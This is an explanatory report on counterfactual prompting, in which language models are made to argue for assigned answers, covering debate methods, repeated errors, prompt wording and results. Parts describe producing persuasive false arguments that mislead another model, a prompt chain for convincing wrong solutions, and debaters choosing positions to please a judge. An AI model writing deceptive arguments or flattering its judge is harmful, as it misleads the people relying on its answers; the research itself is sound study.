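# Counterfactual prompting: making language models argue for answers they would not choose

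## What counterfactual prompting is and why it is used

Counterfactual prompting is a way of questioning a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) in which the user picks an answer and has the model treat it as correct and argue for it. The user asks "Why is B the correct answer?" instead of "What is the answer?" Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) used almost exactly that wording in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*. The instruction stays the same whether B is right or wrong, and whether or not the model would have picked it. B is the assigned answer, and the model's argument for it is a forced justification. Users usually request a justification for each of several candidate answers and compare the results.

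The correct answer to the question "Which planet has the shortest day, (A) Jupiter, (B) Saturn, (C) Earth or (D) Mars?" is Jupiter, whose day lasts a little under ten hours. A model told to defend Saturn might write that Saturn is a gas giant, that it rotates once in less than eleven hours, and that this spin visibly flattens it at the poles. These claims are all true, but they don't show that Saturn has the shortest day, because they leave out Jupiter's shorter one.

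A model can write such a case for an answer it would almost never have given, and the reason lies in how it produces text. It works one word at a time (strictly one token, which is a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Write *q* for the question, *a* for an answer and *e* for an explanation that follows it. The probability that the model gives both is

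p(a, e | q) = p(a | q) × p(e | q, a).

Suppose the model gives Saturn a probability p(a | q) of 2% under the ordinary question. It will then rarely write an explanation for Saturn, however good that explanation might be. The counterfactual prompt supplies *a*, so the first factor drops out and only the second determines what the model writes. A sentence can have a high probability under the second factor even if *a* is unlikely, as long as it fits a text that argues for Saturn.

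Models can also argue for a wrong answer without being told to, once they have stated it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then backed it with at least one false claim. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so missing knowledge did not explain most of the false claims. Both models are long out of date, but current ones still generate text by continuing what is already there.

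Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this to argue for the technique in *Think Twice Before Trusting*. They reason that a model's bias towards its preferred answer affects the step from question to answer, and that a prompt avoids that step if it starts from the answer and works back to the reasons. This seems right, but the justifications may still be biased. A model that has learned a popular misconception may well argue more fully for the misconception than for the truth, and assigning the answer does not prevent this.

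### Other uses of the name

In this report, counterfactual prompting means keeping the question unchanged and assigning the model an answer to argue for. Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for several procedures that change the question, so a search for the term will return those too.

One of these procedures is a test for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use "counterfactual prompting" to mean changing a single attribute in a prompt and checking whether the output changes. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical vignettes, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Merely rewording a sentence in each vignette changed the answer in 14.1%. The number of changed answers alone therefore cannot establish that a model is sensitive to gender in particular.

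Another procedure edits a question so that its answer should change. In *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, Kim and Hwang (2025) had models replace "after" with "before" in questions such as "Did they get married after they moved to Maine?", answer the new version, and then reconsider the original with that answer in mind, since the couple cannot have married both before and after the move. On one test of event order, GPT-4o's rate of inconsistent predictions was 8.0% with this method and 17.4% with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

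The name also covers a kind of self-explanation in which the user asks a model what change to its input would alter its output. One task in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) has the model judge whether one sentence follows from another, then rewrite the second sentence so that its own verdict would change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model then classifies the text it edited, which shows whether it predicted its own behaviour correctly.

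The senses of "counterfactual" sometimes overlap. Before trying assigned answers, Li and colleagues experimented with pairs of texts that differed by a small human edit, which reversed the correct label. A model that gives both texts the same label must be wrong about at least one, so the researchers lowered its confidence score in those cases, and the scores then separated right answers from wrong ones better. But such pairs need human editors and are scarce, so the researchers had the model justify every candidate answer to get a similar comparison without edited pairs.

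### Errors that repeat

The technique grew out of a difficulty with checking a model's answers by asking the same model again. There are two common ways to do this. In reflection, the user shows the model its answer and asks it to criticise and revise it. In self-consistency, the user samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the most common one. The model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer.

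Sampling a model's answer several times works well for catching errors when the wrong answers differ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, told to respond only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Anyone comparing those answers would have noticed the problem. But if the model gives the same wrong date every time, sampling won't reveal the error.

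Fang and colleagues measured how often this happened with GPT-3.5-turbo on CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) and HoVer (claims to judge true or false using several pieces of evidence). For each of four methods, they calculated the share of wrong answers that came from a repeated error, which they defined differently for each method.

| Method | What counted as a repeated error | Share of all errors |
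|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The revised answer is the same wrong answer as the first | Over half |
| Self-contrast (the model writes varied prompts for itself and compares the results) | All three initial answers are the same and wrong | Over half |
| Multi-agent debate (several copies of the model discuss their answers) | All three initial answers are the same and wrong | Over half |
| Self-consistency (seven samples and a vote) | Six of the seven answers are the same and wrong | About 40% |

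The last column shouldn't be used to rank the methods, because three matching answers out of three is an easier condition to meet than six out of seven. The researchers attribute the lower figure for voting to its larger number of samples and greater randomness. HoVer also has only two possible answers, so any two wrong ones automatically agree. If seven answers to a true-or-false question were independent and each had a 40% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong on about 29% of questions, but six or more would be wrong on only 1.9%. About one error in fifteen would then meet the definition, far below the observed 40%.

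GPT-3.5 is an old model whose percentages are no guide to current systems, but the problem persists in newer models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter definition of a repeated error: the model's single most probable response is wrong, and fifteen random samples all mean the same thing as that response. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, scattered errors fell sharply as model size increased, while the number of repeated errors held steady or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

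These repeated errors are also the hardest to catch. Error detectors are commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. Tan and colleagues tried a detector that scores answers by how much the meaning varies between samples. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it reached 88% on scattered errors but only 46% on repeated ones, slightly below chance. This is unsurprising, because if confidence is the share of samples that agree with the target answer (the model's own first answer, which is being checked), fifteen identical wrong samples give a confidence of 100%. Such a score is badly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match the share of answers that prove correct. Li and colleagues use "over-trust" for the general tendency of models to rate their own wrong answers as probably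 right.

Models that reason at length before answering have changed the picture without removing the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, switching only the reasoning mode on or off. He computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, that chance is

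C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1).

It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of competition math problems. Several of the individual differences are within statistical noise, so the evidence for the increase is that all ten were in the same direction. Meanwhile, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model makes fewer mistakes, but sampling is less likely to expose the remaining ones.

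*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlated errors: *N* attempts whose errors have an average correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent attempts, so at ρ = 0.3 eight attempts are equivalent to about 2.6. Varying the prompt to give each attempt a different reasoning strategy, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, did not solve the problem of correlated errors in that mathematics competition, although it should lower ρ.

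Fang and colleagues trace repeated errors to the fact that reflection and sampling both let the model choose its answer, so its biases determine the choice each time. Counterfactual prompting assigns the answer instead. If Jupiter is among the candidates, the model will be made to argue for Jupiter, even if it would have answered Saturn in all of a thousand samples. Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors tend to be peculiar to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. Someone with access to a second, unrelated model can therefore also get a good deal of independent checking from it without assigning any answers.

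### The two questions behind the technique

A set of forced justifications does not by itself settle which answer is right, so researchers use the justifications in several ways. Fang and colleagues add a critic, a model told to attack a justification, and then a judge, the person or model that reads the arguments and decides between the answers. Li and colleagues give the model all the justifications together and ask how confident it is in each answer. Others show the arguments to human judges or train models on them.

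The existence of an argument for an answer is no evidence that the answer is right, since the model will produce one for any answer. The argument is informative only if it has some feature that a judge can recognise and that appears more often in justifications of right answers than of wrong ones. Fang and colleagues expect such a difference because they think a case for a wrong answer inevitably contains fabricated reasoning and factual errors. The case for Saturn shows that this is not always true, but invented support is common. Confabulation is a plausible justification with invented support, or one that gives a false account of why the model chose an answer. The second kind arises easily with forced justifications. The user chose Saturn, so a paragraph arguing for Saturn cannot faithfully explain the model's choice, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

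Writing the argument may distort the model's later judgment. Once the model has written a justification *e* at the user's request, its next answer depends on that text too, so a user who then asks for a verdict gets p(a | q, e) instead of p(a | q). Psychologists have studied a human counterpart, in which people deliberately consider the opposite of what they think.

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write the most persuasive false argument it could for a wrong option, then put the argument into the prompt of another model, Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen had answered every question correctly in all seven preliminary checks, and without advice it got about 1% of them wrong. It got 67% wrong when a note asserting the wrong option, followed by the false argument, was placed before the question. Without the argument, the note caused the most errors when placed just after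 the options, where Qwen got 22% wrong. The argument itself therefore caused much of the increase in errors.

How far this applies to counterfactual prompting is less clear. Qwen read an argument for one side only, which it had not written, whereas a judge in the methods above reads arguments for rival answers. Ni had also turned off the model's extended reasoning mode and limited its explanation to a few sentences. A user can at least separate the writing from the judging by asking for the verdict in a fresh conversation. But the judge still has to read the arguments to compare them, and Qwen was misled by an argument it had only read.

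## Choosing the candidate answers and writing the instruction

### Where the candidates come from

A multiple-choice question comes with its candidate answers, and a true-or-false claim has only two. If the list includes the right answer, a user who asks the model to justify every option will get an argument for the right one too.

Open questions have no such list, so Fang and colleagues made one by sampling. They had the model answer each question several times, writing out its reasoning, and then treated the different answers as multiple-choice options. Their method scored highest on all four datasets they tried, three of mathematics problems and one of machine translation, but only by small margins. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it got 83.0% right, compared with 81.7% for a plain vote over samples.

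Sampling lets the model's biases back in, though. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* in each sample, the chance that *n* independent samples include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2%, three samples have about a 6% chance of including the right answer, and it takes 35 samples to reach an even chance. On the questions where Tan and colleagues got the same wrong answer fifteen times out of fifteen, sampling would have produced only that answer as a candidate. A critic or judge could then choose the right answer only if it generated that answer itself. So on open questions the technique may miss the repeated errors it is supposed to catch. Fang and colleagues list this among their limitations and call for better ways of finding the correct answer.

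One such way is to use a second model, since consistent errors tend to be specific to one model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Li and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and had GPT-3.5 justify both. Their method's confidence scores had an AUROC of 62.3%, about the same as simpler methods such as measuring the agreement between sampled chains of thought (62.9%). Combining their method with another confidence score raised the AUROC to 64.4%, the best in the comparison. Two models that learned from much the same internet text can share a misconception, so a second model may help less on these questions than on others.

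Li and colleagues also mention retrieval, which means searching documents for possible answers. An easier method is to ask the model for its several best guesses in a single reply, as they do in a prompt used for another purpose. A model that repeats one answer across separate samples has to name others when asked for five different guesses at once, though the right answer may still not be among them.

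### How many candidates to use

For multiple-choice questions, Fang and colleagues mostly used two candidates: the most common of three sampled answers, and another drawn at random from the remaining options. They also tried more candidates on 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA (questions about a short text, with four options). The judge's final accuracy fell as the number of candidates rose. They attributed this to confusion from too many wrong arguments.

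The judge's accuracy fell even though the right answer must have been among the candidates more often as the list grew. Suppose that the most common answer is right 75% of the time, which is about what GPT-3.5 scored on CommonsenseQA with a chain of thought. A second candidate from the other four options is right in a quarter of the remaining cases, so a pair contains the right answer 0.75 + 0.25 × ¼ ≈ 81% of the time. With three candidates the figure is 87.5%, and with all five it is 100%. However, the sample was only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

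The same arithmetic is a reason not to use only two candidates. When the model's favourite answer is wrong and the second candidate is drawn at random, the model argues for the right answer in only one case out of four. A user who knows the subject can improve these odds by choosing a plausible second candidate.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, got better confidence estimates as they added justifications, both on CommonsenseQA and on SNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

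These findings are compatible because the two tests measured different outcomes. Fang and colleagues counted how often a judge picked the right answer, and each extra argument for a wrong answer is another chance to mislead the judge. Li and colleagues fixed the target answer before the model wrote any arguments, so the extra arguments could change only the confidence in that answer. They then measured whether right target answers got higher confidence than wrong ones. If the arguments for rival answers lowered confidence in every target answer by 20 points, the ranking of target answers by confidence wouldn't change. The ranking improves if the arguments lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. But a judge that has to choose will make a new mistake whenever the same 20-point drop puts a right answer below one of its rivals.

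Each added candidate also requires more calls to the model. Fang and colleagues' method takes ten calls for two candidates: three samples to find the favourite, then a justification, a criticism and a reply for each candidate, and one verdict. Each further candidate adds three calls, so five candidates would take nineteen. Even with two, the method used about 2,470 tokens on a CommonsenseQA question, compared with 103 for a single chain of thought. Li and colleagues' method takes one call per candidate and two more for the scoring, or seven for a question with five options.

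Users should probably choose two or three plausible candidates when they want the model to pick an answer, but they should use the whole list for a confidence score. Both tests used GPT-3.5, and a current model may well handle more arguments without mixing them up.

### Wording the instruction

In the constructed example in the table, the question is whether Greenland or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) has the larger area. The DRC is larger, at about 2.34 million square kilometres to Greenland's 2.17 million, but Mercator maps greatly exaggerate Greenland's size, and many people would pick it.

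| Assigned answer | Prompt | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | Which has the larger area, Greenland or the Democratic Republic of the Congo? Why is Greenland the correct answer? Begin with "The answer is Greenland because" and write at most 60 words. | The answer is Greenland because it is the largest island in the world. It covers more than two million square kilometres, which is more than New Guinea and Borneo, the next two largest islands, put together. |
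| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Which has the larger area, Greenland or the Democratic Republic of the Congo? Why is the Democratic Republic of the Congo the correct answer? Begin with "The answer is the Democratic Republic of the Congo because" and write at most 60 words. | The answer is the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it covers about 2.34 million square kilometres and Greenland only about 2.17 million. It is larger by some 170,000 square kilometres, or nearly 8%. |

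Like the earlier case for Saturn, the case for Greenland contains only true statements, but none of them answers the question. The Congo is not an island, and the paragraph doesn't give its area.

The two prompts differ only in the answer they name. If one asked why an answer *is* correct and the other why it *might be*, the second argument could be weaker just because of the wording. The word limit serves a similar purpose. *Arguing for the truth*, a small study of debates between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, capped the length of every statement so that the judge would not favour a debater for writing more.

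Fang and colleagues' basic prompt has the same form as the ones in the table. "Why is Greenland the correct answer?" presupposes that Greenland is correct. Nothing in the question shows the model that the user picked Greenland arbitrarily, or that another copy of the model is getting the same question about the Congo. The model may take the premise as information and argue in earnest, or it may recognise the premise as false and correct the user.

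A user can be more open and write, "Assume that Greenland is the larger of the two, and give the reasons." The model can comply without asserting anything it would otherwise deny, so it should be less likely to refuse. But the wording also suggests that the user may not believe the answer, and the model may put an "if" in front of every claim.

A debating role gives the model much more information, as in "You are Debater A. Argue that Greenland is larger. Debater B will argue for the Congo, and a judge will decide." The model can then attack the rival answer in advance. Because its task is to win, it may also write whatever it expects the judge to like. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models choose which side of a moral or otherwise subjective question to defend before a judge. They described the judge to each model as someone likely to disagree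 with the view the model had consistently given beforehand. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. Assigning the position removes that choice, but a model that chooses its side to suit the judge may well choose its arguments the same way.

Finally, the user can write the start of the model's reply, "The answer is Greenland because", and have the model continue from there. This comes closest to the probability p(e | q, a) from the previous section, in which the answer is given. Nothing in the text shows that the user supplied the answer, so it appears to be the model's own. This may affect the model's verdict if the user later asks for one, because models can show an ownership bias, which is higher confidence in an answer that appears as their own words. The method also needs an interface that lets users write part of the reply, which not every provider offers.

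Fang and colleagues came close to the same effect with an ordinary prompt that told the model to begin its reply with "The answer is" followed by the assigned answer. The model writes those words itself, and the rest of its reply depends on them.

It is still unclear which of these forms works best. Fang and colleagues used different wordings for different tasks. For HoVer they asked why the claim was true or false, and for commonsense questions they asked the model to try to explain why the answer might be a given option. We therefore can't use their results to separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

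Li and colleagues did test wording, though only within one kind of prompt. They had ChatGPT rephrase their justification prompt three times and measured the AUROC of the resulting confidence scores. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the rephrased prompts averaged 84.2%, slightly better than the original's 83.4%. On HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged 62.7%, compared with the original's 69.9%. Li and colleagues call the overall effect mild, but the seven-point drop on HANS is larger than many of the differences between the methods they compare. Rephrasing the later prompt, which asks for the confidence scores, made less difference.

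A judge's instructions can matter in the same way. Sorkin (2024), in *AI Debate Stability*, had GPT-3.5 judge arguments about algebra and changed "think about" to "think thoroughly through" in the request. Correct verdicts dropped from seven out of eight to two. Eight questions are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the drop is a good reason to try more than one wording before trusting a result.

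### A separate conversation for each justification

Suppose a user asks for the case for Greenland and then, in the same conversation, for the case for the Congo. The first argument is in the model's context when it writes the second, *e*₂, so the probability of *e*₂ is p(e₂ | q, a₂, a₁, e₁) instead of p(e₂ | q, a₂). Having just stated that Greenland is larger, the model may apologise and retract the claim, treat both arguments as an exercise, or spend most of its 60 words rebutting the first argument. In the last case, only the argument for the Congo responds to the opposing one.

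That advantage does appear in debates. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues compared debates in which both sides wrote at the same time with debates in which the second debater could read the first one's argument before writing. The judge significantly favoured the second debater when the two took turns. That debater also had the last word, so reading the opponent's argument may not account for all of the advantage.

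*Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs* describes a debate about biographies in which the assistants could see each other's responses and mostly copied them. It suggests that training on human ratings makes models agreeable. This is an anecdote about older models, but if a model copies the opposing argument instead of defending its assigned answer, the judge has very little to compare.

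Both problems disappear if each conversation contains only the question, the assigned answer and the instruction. Fang and colleagues gave each answer to a separate copy of the model, and Li and colleagues made a separate call for each justification. Someone using a chatbot would also need to turn off any feature that carries information over from earlier chats.

### When the model will not make the case

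A model may refuse to argue for an answer, or hedge so much that it makes no argument, but these failures are easy to see. Li and colleagues found a less obvious one when they tried their method on Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. Instead of justifying the assigned answer, Gemini tended to choose its own answer and justify that. On a set of product reviews, their method then did slightly worse than asking the model for its best guesses and their probabilities, with an AUROC of 82.0% against 84.0%. A user who doesn't read the output may believe there is an argument for each answer when both arguments support the same one.

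Sorkin studied self-defeating arguments, in which the debater admits or hints that its assigned answer is wrong. On abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 produced such arguments by default, even when the prompt told it not to deviate from the assigned answer. Wrong answers are hard to argue for in algebra. A debater can argue for Greenland using only true facts about islands, but a proof of a false result has to contain a false step, and a model that can do the algebra will often recognise it.

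Sorkin avoided this problem with four prompts. Sorkin first asked GPT-4 to answer the question as well as it could, then gave it the assigned answer, said that answer was incorrect, and asked what mistakes could have led to it. In the third prompt, GPT-4 had to select one mistake and describe in detail how it would produce the answer. In the last, it had to write a complete incorrect solution based on that mistake, in the style of a confident student. These prompts almost completely eliminated self-defeating responses on the algebra questions.

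Sorkin's prompts require the user to know which answers are wrong. Someone checking an unknown answer can't honestly call it incorrect, and calling every candidate incorrect would make the model invent a mistake that leads to the right answer too. The prompts are useful for producing convincing false arguments, for instance to test whether a judge can see through them, but not for finding out which answer is true.

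*Arguing for the truth* reports the same behaviour in 2024 models from two companies. It used 25 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a reading test, and 25 questions from MMLU, and ran each debate twice with the sides exchanged. In several debates on mathematics and physics, both debaters switched answers midway, sometimes to one that was not among the options. Some debaters with a wrong answer admitted the mistake and proposed working out the right one together. In a note to the human evaluator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the instruction to hold its position but wrote that "as a mathematician, I must acknowledge when a mathematical argument is definitively incorrect".

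The write-up suggests that the role was responsible. The MMLU prompts cast the models as experts in the subject, such as physicists, while the BoolQ prompts cast them as skilled debaters. That may be part of it, but the questions changed along with the role. The philosophy and law prompts in MMLU were also tailored to their subjects, yet the most notable cases came from algebra, college mathematics and physics. This points at least as much to the kind of question as to the role. Giving the same algebra problems to an "expert mathematician" and a "skilled debater" could settle it.

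Newer models can write against their own view. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each argued both sides of 145 questions on which it had a stable opinion. GPT-5 then compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, and rated the ones that opposed the model's opinion higher in quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. But the questions had no established right answer, so a debater never had to defend something it could recognise as a plain error.

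Questions of fact still seem to need some care. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would use the ambiguity of their statements to argue for much the same position in different words. As a precaution, they required every argument to fit a broader position. For example, a debater whose statement implied that supersonic aircraft had never existed had to argue consistently with that. This rule only works if the user can say what each answer implies.

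Other recent evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the false arguments in Ni's experiment, so a current model will write such arguments at least when the user openly asks for false ones. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), models argued for assigned answers in conversation with people, and some of the wrong positions were hard to maintain coherently.

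With any model, it is worth checking that each justification concludes with the assigned answer and never calls another answer correct. If one fails, the user can ask again in a new conversation. It also helps to count the failures for each candidate. If a model argues readily for the Congo but keeps abandoning the case for Greenland, that is some evidence for the Congo, and Fang and colleagues found that agents defending false claims abandoned them under criticism more often than agents defending true ones. But these failures mostly show which answer the model already prefers. A model that has mistakenly learned that Greenland is larger will abandon the case for the Congo instead, and a user who counts the failures as votes will repeat its mistake.

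## Comparing the arguments to pick an answer

### What a forced justification can prove

A forced justification is evidence for an answer only if arguments for true answers tend to withstand scrutiny better than arguments for false ones. A larger difference makes the justification stronger evidence.

Suppose answer B has a 30% chance of being right, and a critic attacks the case for it. If B is true, the case survives 60% of the time, and if B is false, it survives 30% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that B is true once its case has survived:

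P(B | survives) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%.

If the case for B had collapsed, the probability of B would have dropped to about 20%. If the case were 60% likely to survive whether B was true or false, its survival would leave the probability of B at 30%.

Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters. Rates of 6% and 3% would also raise B to 46%, but rates of 95% and 90% would raise it only to 31%. So a critic that lets nearly every case through helps little, even though the true answer's case almost always survives.

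Comparing several cases can give a stronger result. Suppose A starts at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%, with the same survival rates of 60% for a true answer and 30% for a false one. If the case for B survives and the other two fail, B rises to 60% and A falls to 34%. This calculation assumes that the three outcomes are independent once we know which answer is true, which is optimistic when one model, with one set of misconceptions, writes all the cases and attacks.

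Anyone can measure these rates for their own model and subject by running the procedure on questions with known answers and counting how often each kind of case survives.

### Debate with assigned answers

Fang and colleagues built their method, counterfactual multi-agent debate, to make the two rates differ. Every role goes to a separate copy of the same model:

1. An advocate gets the question and an assigned answer, and writes a justification.
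2. A critic reads the justification. Its prompt warns that the answer may be wrong and asks it to persuade the advocate of this.
3. The advocate reads the criticism and replies, under instructions to refute it.
4. A judge reads the exchanges for all the candidates and picks an answer.

The critic gets the same instruction for right and wrong answers, so the procedure doesn't reveal which answer is right. In the planet example from the first section, the case for Saturn was accurate but left out Jupiter's shorter day. A critic can supply that fact, and the advocate then has to dispute it or change the subject. The case for Jupiter has no such gap, so its critic has to quibble or invent a flaw.

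Fang and colleagues published the method at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025 and used GPT-3.5-turbo in every role for the main tests. The table gives accuracy for CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA. It gives macro-F1 for BoolQ and for two sets of HoVer claims, those that take three steps to check and those that take four. An F1 score combines precision, the share of "true" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of true claims that get that verdict. Macro-F1 averages the scores for "true" and "false", so a method can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

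| Method | HoVer, 3 steps | HoVer, 4 steps | BoolQ | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 61.1 | 58.9 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 74.7 |
| Self-reflection | 59.9 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.7 |
| Self-consistency (seven samples) | 63.4 | 60.4 | 80.3 | 80.7 | 77.3 |
| Multi-agent debate without assigned answers | 64.8 | 60.7 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Self-contrast | 63.6 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 76.3 |
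| Counterfactual multi-agent debate | 67.6 | 63.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 79.3 |

The method came first on every dataset, but often by very little. BoolQ, CosmosQA and CommonsenseQA had 300 questions each, and the method beat its best rival by four questions on CosmosQA and six on CommonsenseQA. If two equally good methods disagreed on 20 questions where one of them was right, a given method would lead by at least four questions about a quarter of the time by chance. The HoVer results are stronger evidence because they cover 1,835 and 1,039 claims. On CommonsenseQA, the method also led with two small open models, by four questions with Llama 2 7B and three with Llama 3 8B.

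The choice of candidates limited how much the method could gain. By the estimate in the previous section, the pairs of candidates on CommonsenseQA contained the right answer only about 81% of the time. The method's accuracy of 79.3% is already close to that limit, so a better second candidate might have produced a clearer result.

#### Which advocates gave way

Fang and colleagues also measured how much more often advocates of false answers retreat. On HoVer, one advocate argued that each claim was true and another that it was false, and each faced a critic for one round. Although the prompts told them to hold their positions, more than half of the pairs ended in agreement. The advocate of the wrong answer switched in about 34% of cases, and the advocate of the right answer in about 24%. (These seem to be shares of all the claims, since they add up to 58%.)

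When one side gave way, the remaining side was right about 34 times out of 58, or 59% of the time. A plain chain of thought did about as well on these claims, though the measures differ slightly. In the calculation above, a ratio of 34 to 24 would raise the probability of B from 30% to only 38%. Where the advocates still disagreed, a judge who read both exchanges was right twice as often as wrong. The text of the debate therefore seems to have been better evidence than which side gave way.

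Accuracy fell as Fang and colleagues added rounds. More rounds would help if each were an independent test, and B would then be at 63% after surviving two attacks. But the researchers suspect that advocates and critics drift from their assigned positions back to the model's own bias.

An experiment in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) makes this plausible. Two copies of a model debated which move to make in Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. The model already consistently chose one move in the positions they debated, and neither copy was assigned a move to defend. After three rounds, the copies chose the original move even more often, whether or not it was the best one.

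#### What it costs

The method used about 2,470 tokens per CommonsenseQA question, more than three times the 723 that voting over seven samples used. It got six more of the 300 questions right than voting did, using about 87,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer.

A vote over 24 samples would have used the same amount of computation, but Fang and colleagues did not try one. More votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time, so the larger vote might still have done worse than the debate. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the lead came from the debate and how much from the extra computation.

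### Whether the arguments help without a critic

The most informative experiment removed or replaced parts of the method. In one version, the judge saw only the justifications. Two others replaced the critic, one with self-reflection and the other with an ordinary three-round debate.

| What the judge saw | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications only | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Justifications and self-reflection | 78.0 | 76.0 |
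| Justifications and ordinary debate | 67.7 | 72.0 |
| Justifications, criticism and reply | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| *No assigned answers: one chain of thought* | *78.3* | *74.7* |

Judging the justifications alone worked no better than a plain chain of thought. It gave six fewer right answers on CosmosQA and one more on CommonsenseQA, and did worse than a vote on both. The whole improvement came when the judge could also read the criticism and the reply. A user who asks for the best case for each option and picks the most convincing one leaves out both.

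Ordinary debate hurt performance most, scoring nearly eleven points below plain chain of thought on CosmosQA. In this setup at least one advocate starts from a wrong answer and the others may come to accept it, whereas models that debate their own answers may all start out right.

The order of the judge's output may have made the bare justifications look worse than they are. In the prompt that Fang and colleagues print for commonsense questions, the judge has to state its verdict before its reasons, while the chain-of-thought prompt puts the reasons first. The judge can't use reasons it hasn't written yet, so it may have had little chance to work out what was wrong with the arguments.

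#### Two methods that only compare arguments

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) put the whole process into a single prompt, a method they call argument generation. The model argues for and against each option, then selects the one with the strongest argument. In a second version, the model also states the assumptions behind each argument. They compared both versions with direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, using nine models on nine tasks.

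At least one version beat both alternatives in 38 of the 81 combinations, though having two versions gave the method two chances each time. The results table also contains at least one apparent copying error, since Llama 3 70B and the far smaller Qwen2 1.5B have identical scores for all four prompts on one task. On CommonsenseQA, both versions scored lower than a chain of thought for eight of the nine models. With GPT-4o mini, the score dropped from 82.7% to 80.3%, which fits the finding that justifications without outside criticism add little on these questions.

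GPT-4o mini's score fell more on the multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where the wrong options are popular misconceptions. It scored 65.5% with a chain of thought and 56.4% with the basic version. Its score on a free-answer version of the test rose from 82.3% to 91.9%, but GPT-4o mini also graded those answers.

The average gain over a chain of thought was about three points for the small and medium-sized models and one point for the large ones. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy suspect that large models write convincing arguments for wrong options, and suggest having a weak model write the arguments and a strong one rank them. That would help only if using the weak model made the arguments for wrong options less convincing by more than it did the arguments for right ones, because the ranking compares them with each other. The large group had only two models, so there is little evidence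 that the gain shrinks with model size.

The results look much better in *Tree-of-Counterfactual Prompting for Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Weinzierl and Harabagiu, 2024). The task was to decide whether a tweet accepts a topic or claim, rejects it or takes no stance. The model wrote a separate rationale for each of the three labels. Then, with no critic or reply in between, a final prompt had it discuss the strengths and weaknesses of all three and give its verdict in the last sentence.

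On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 62.5 when it answered directly, 71.3 with a chain of thought and 79.1 with the three rationales. On tweets about five controversial topics, such as abortion and climate change, the scores were 67.9, 70.5 and 77.1.

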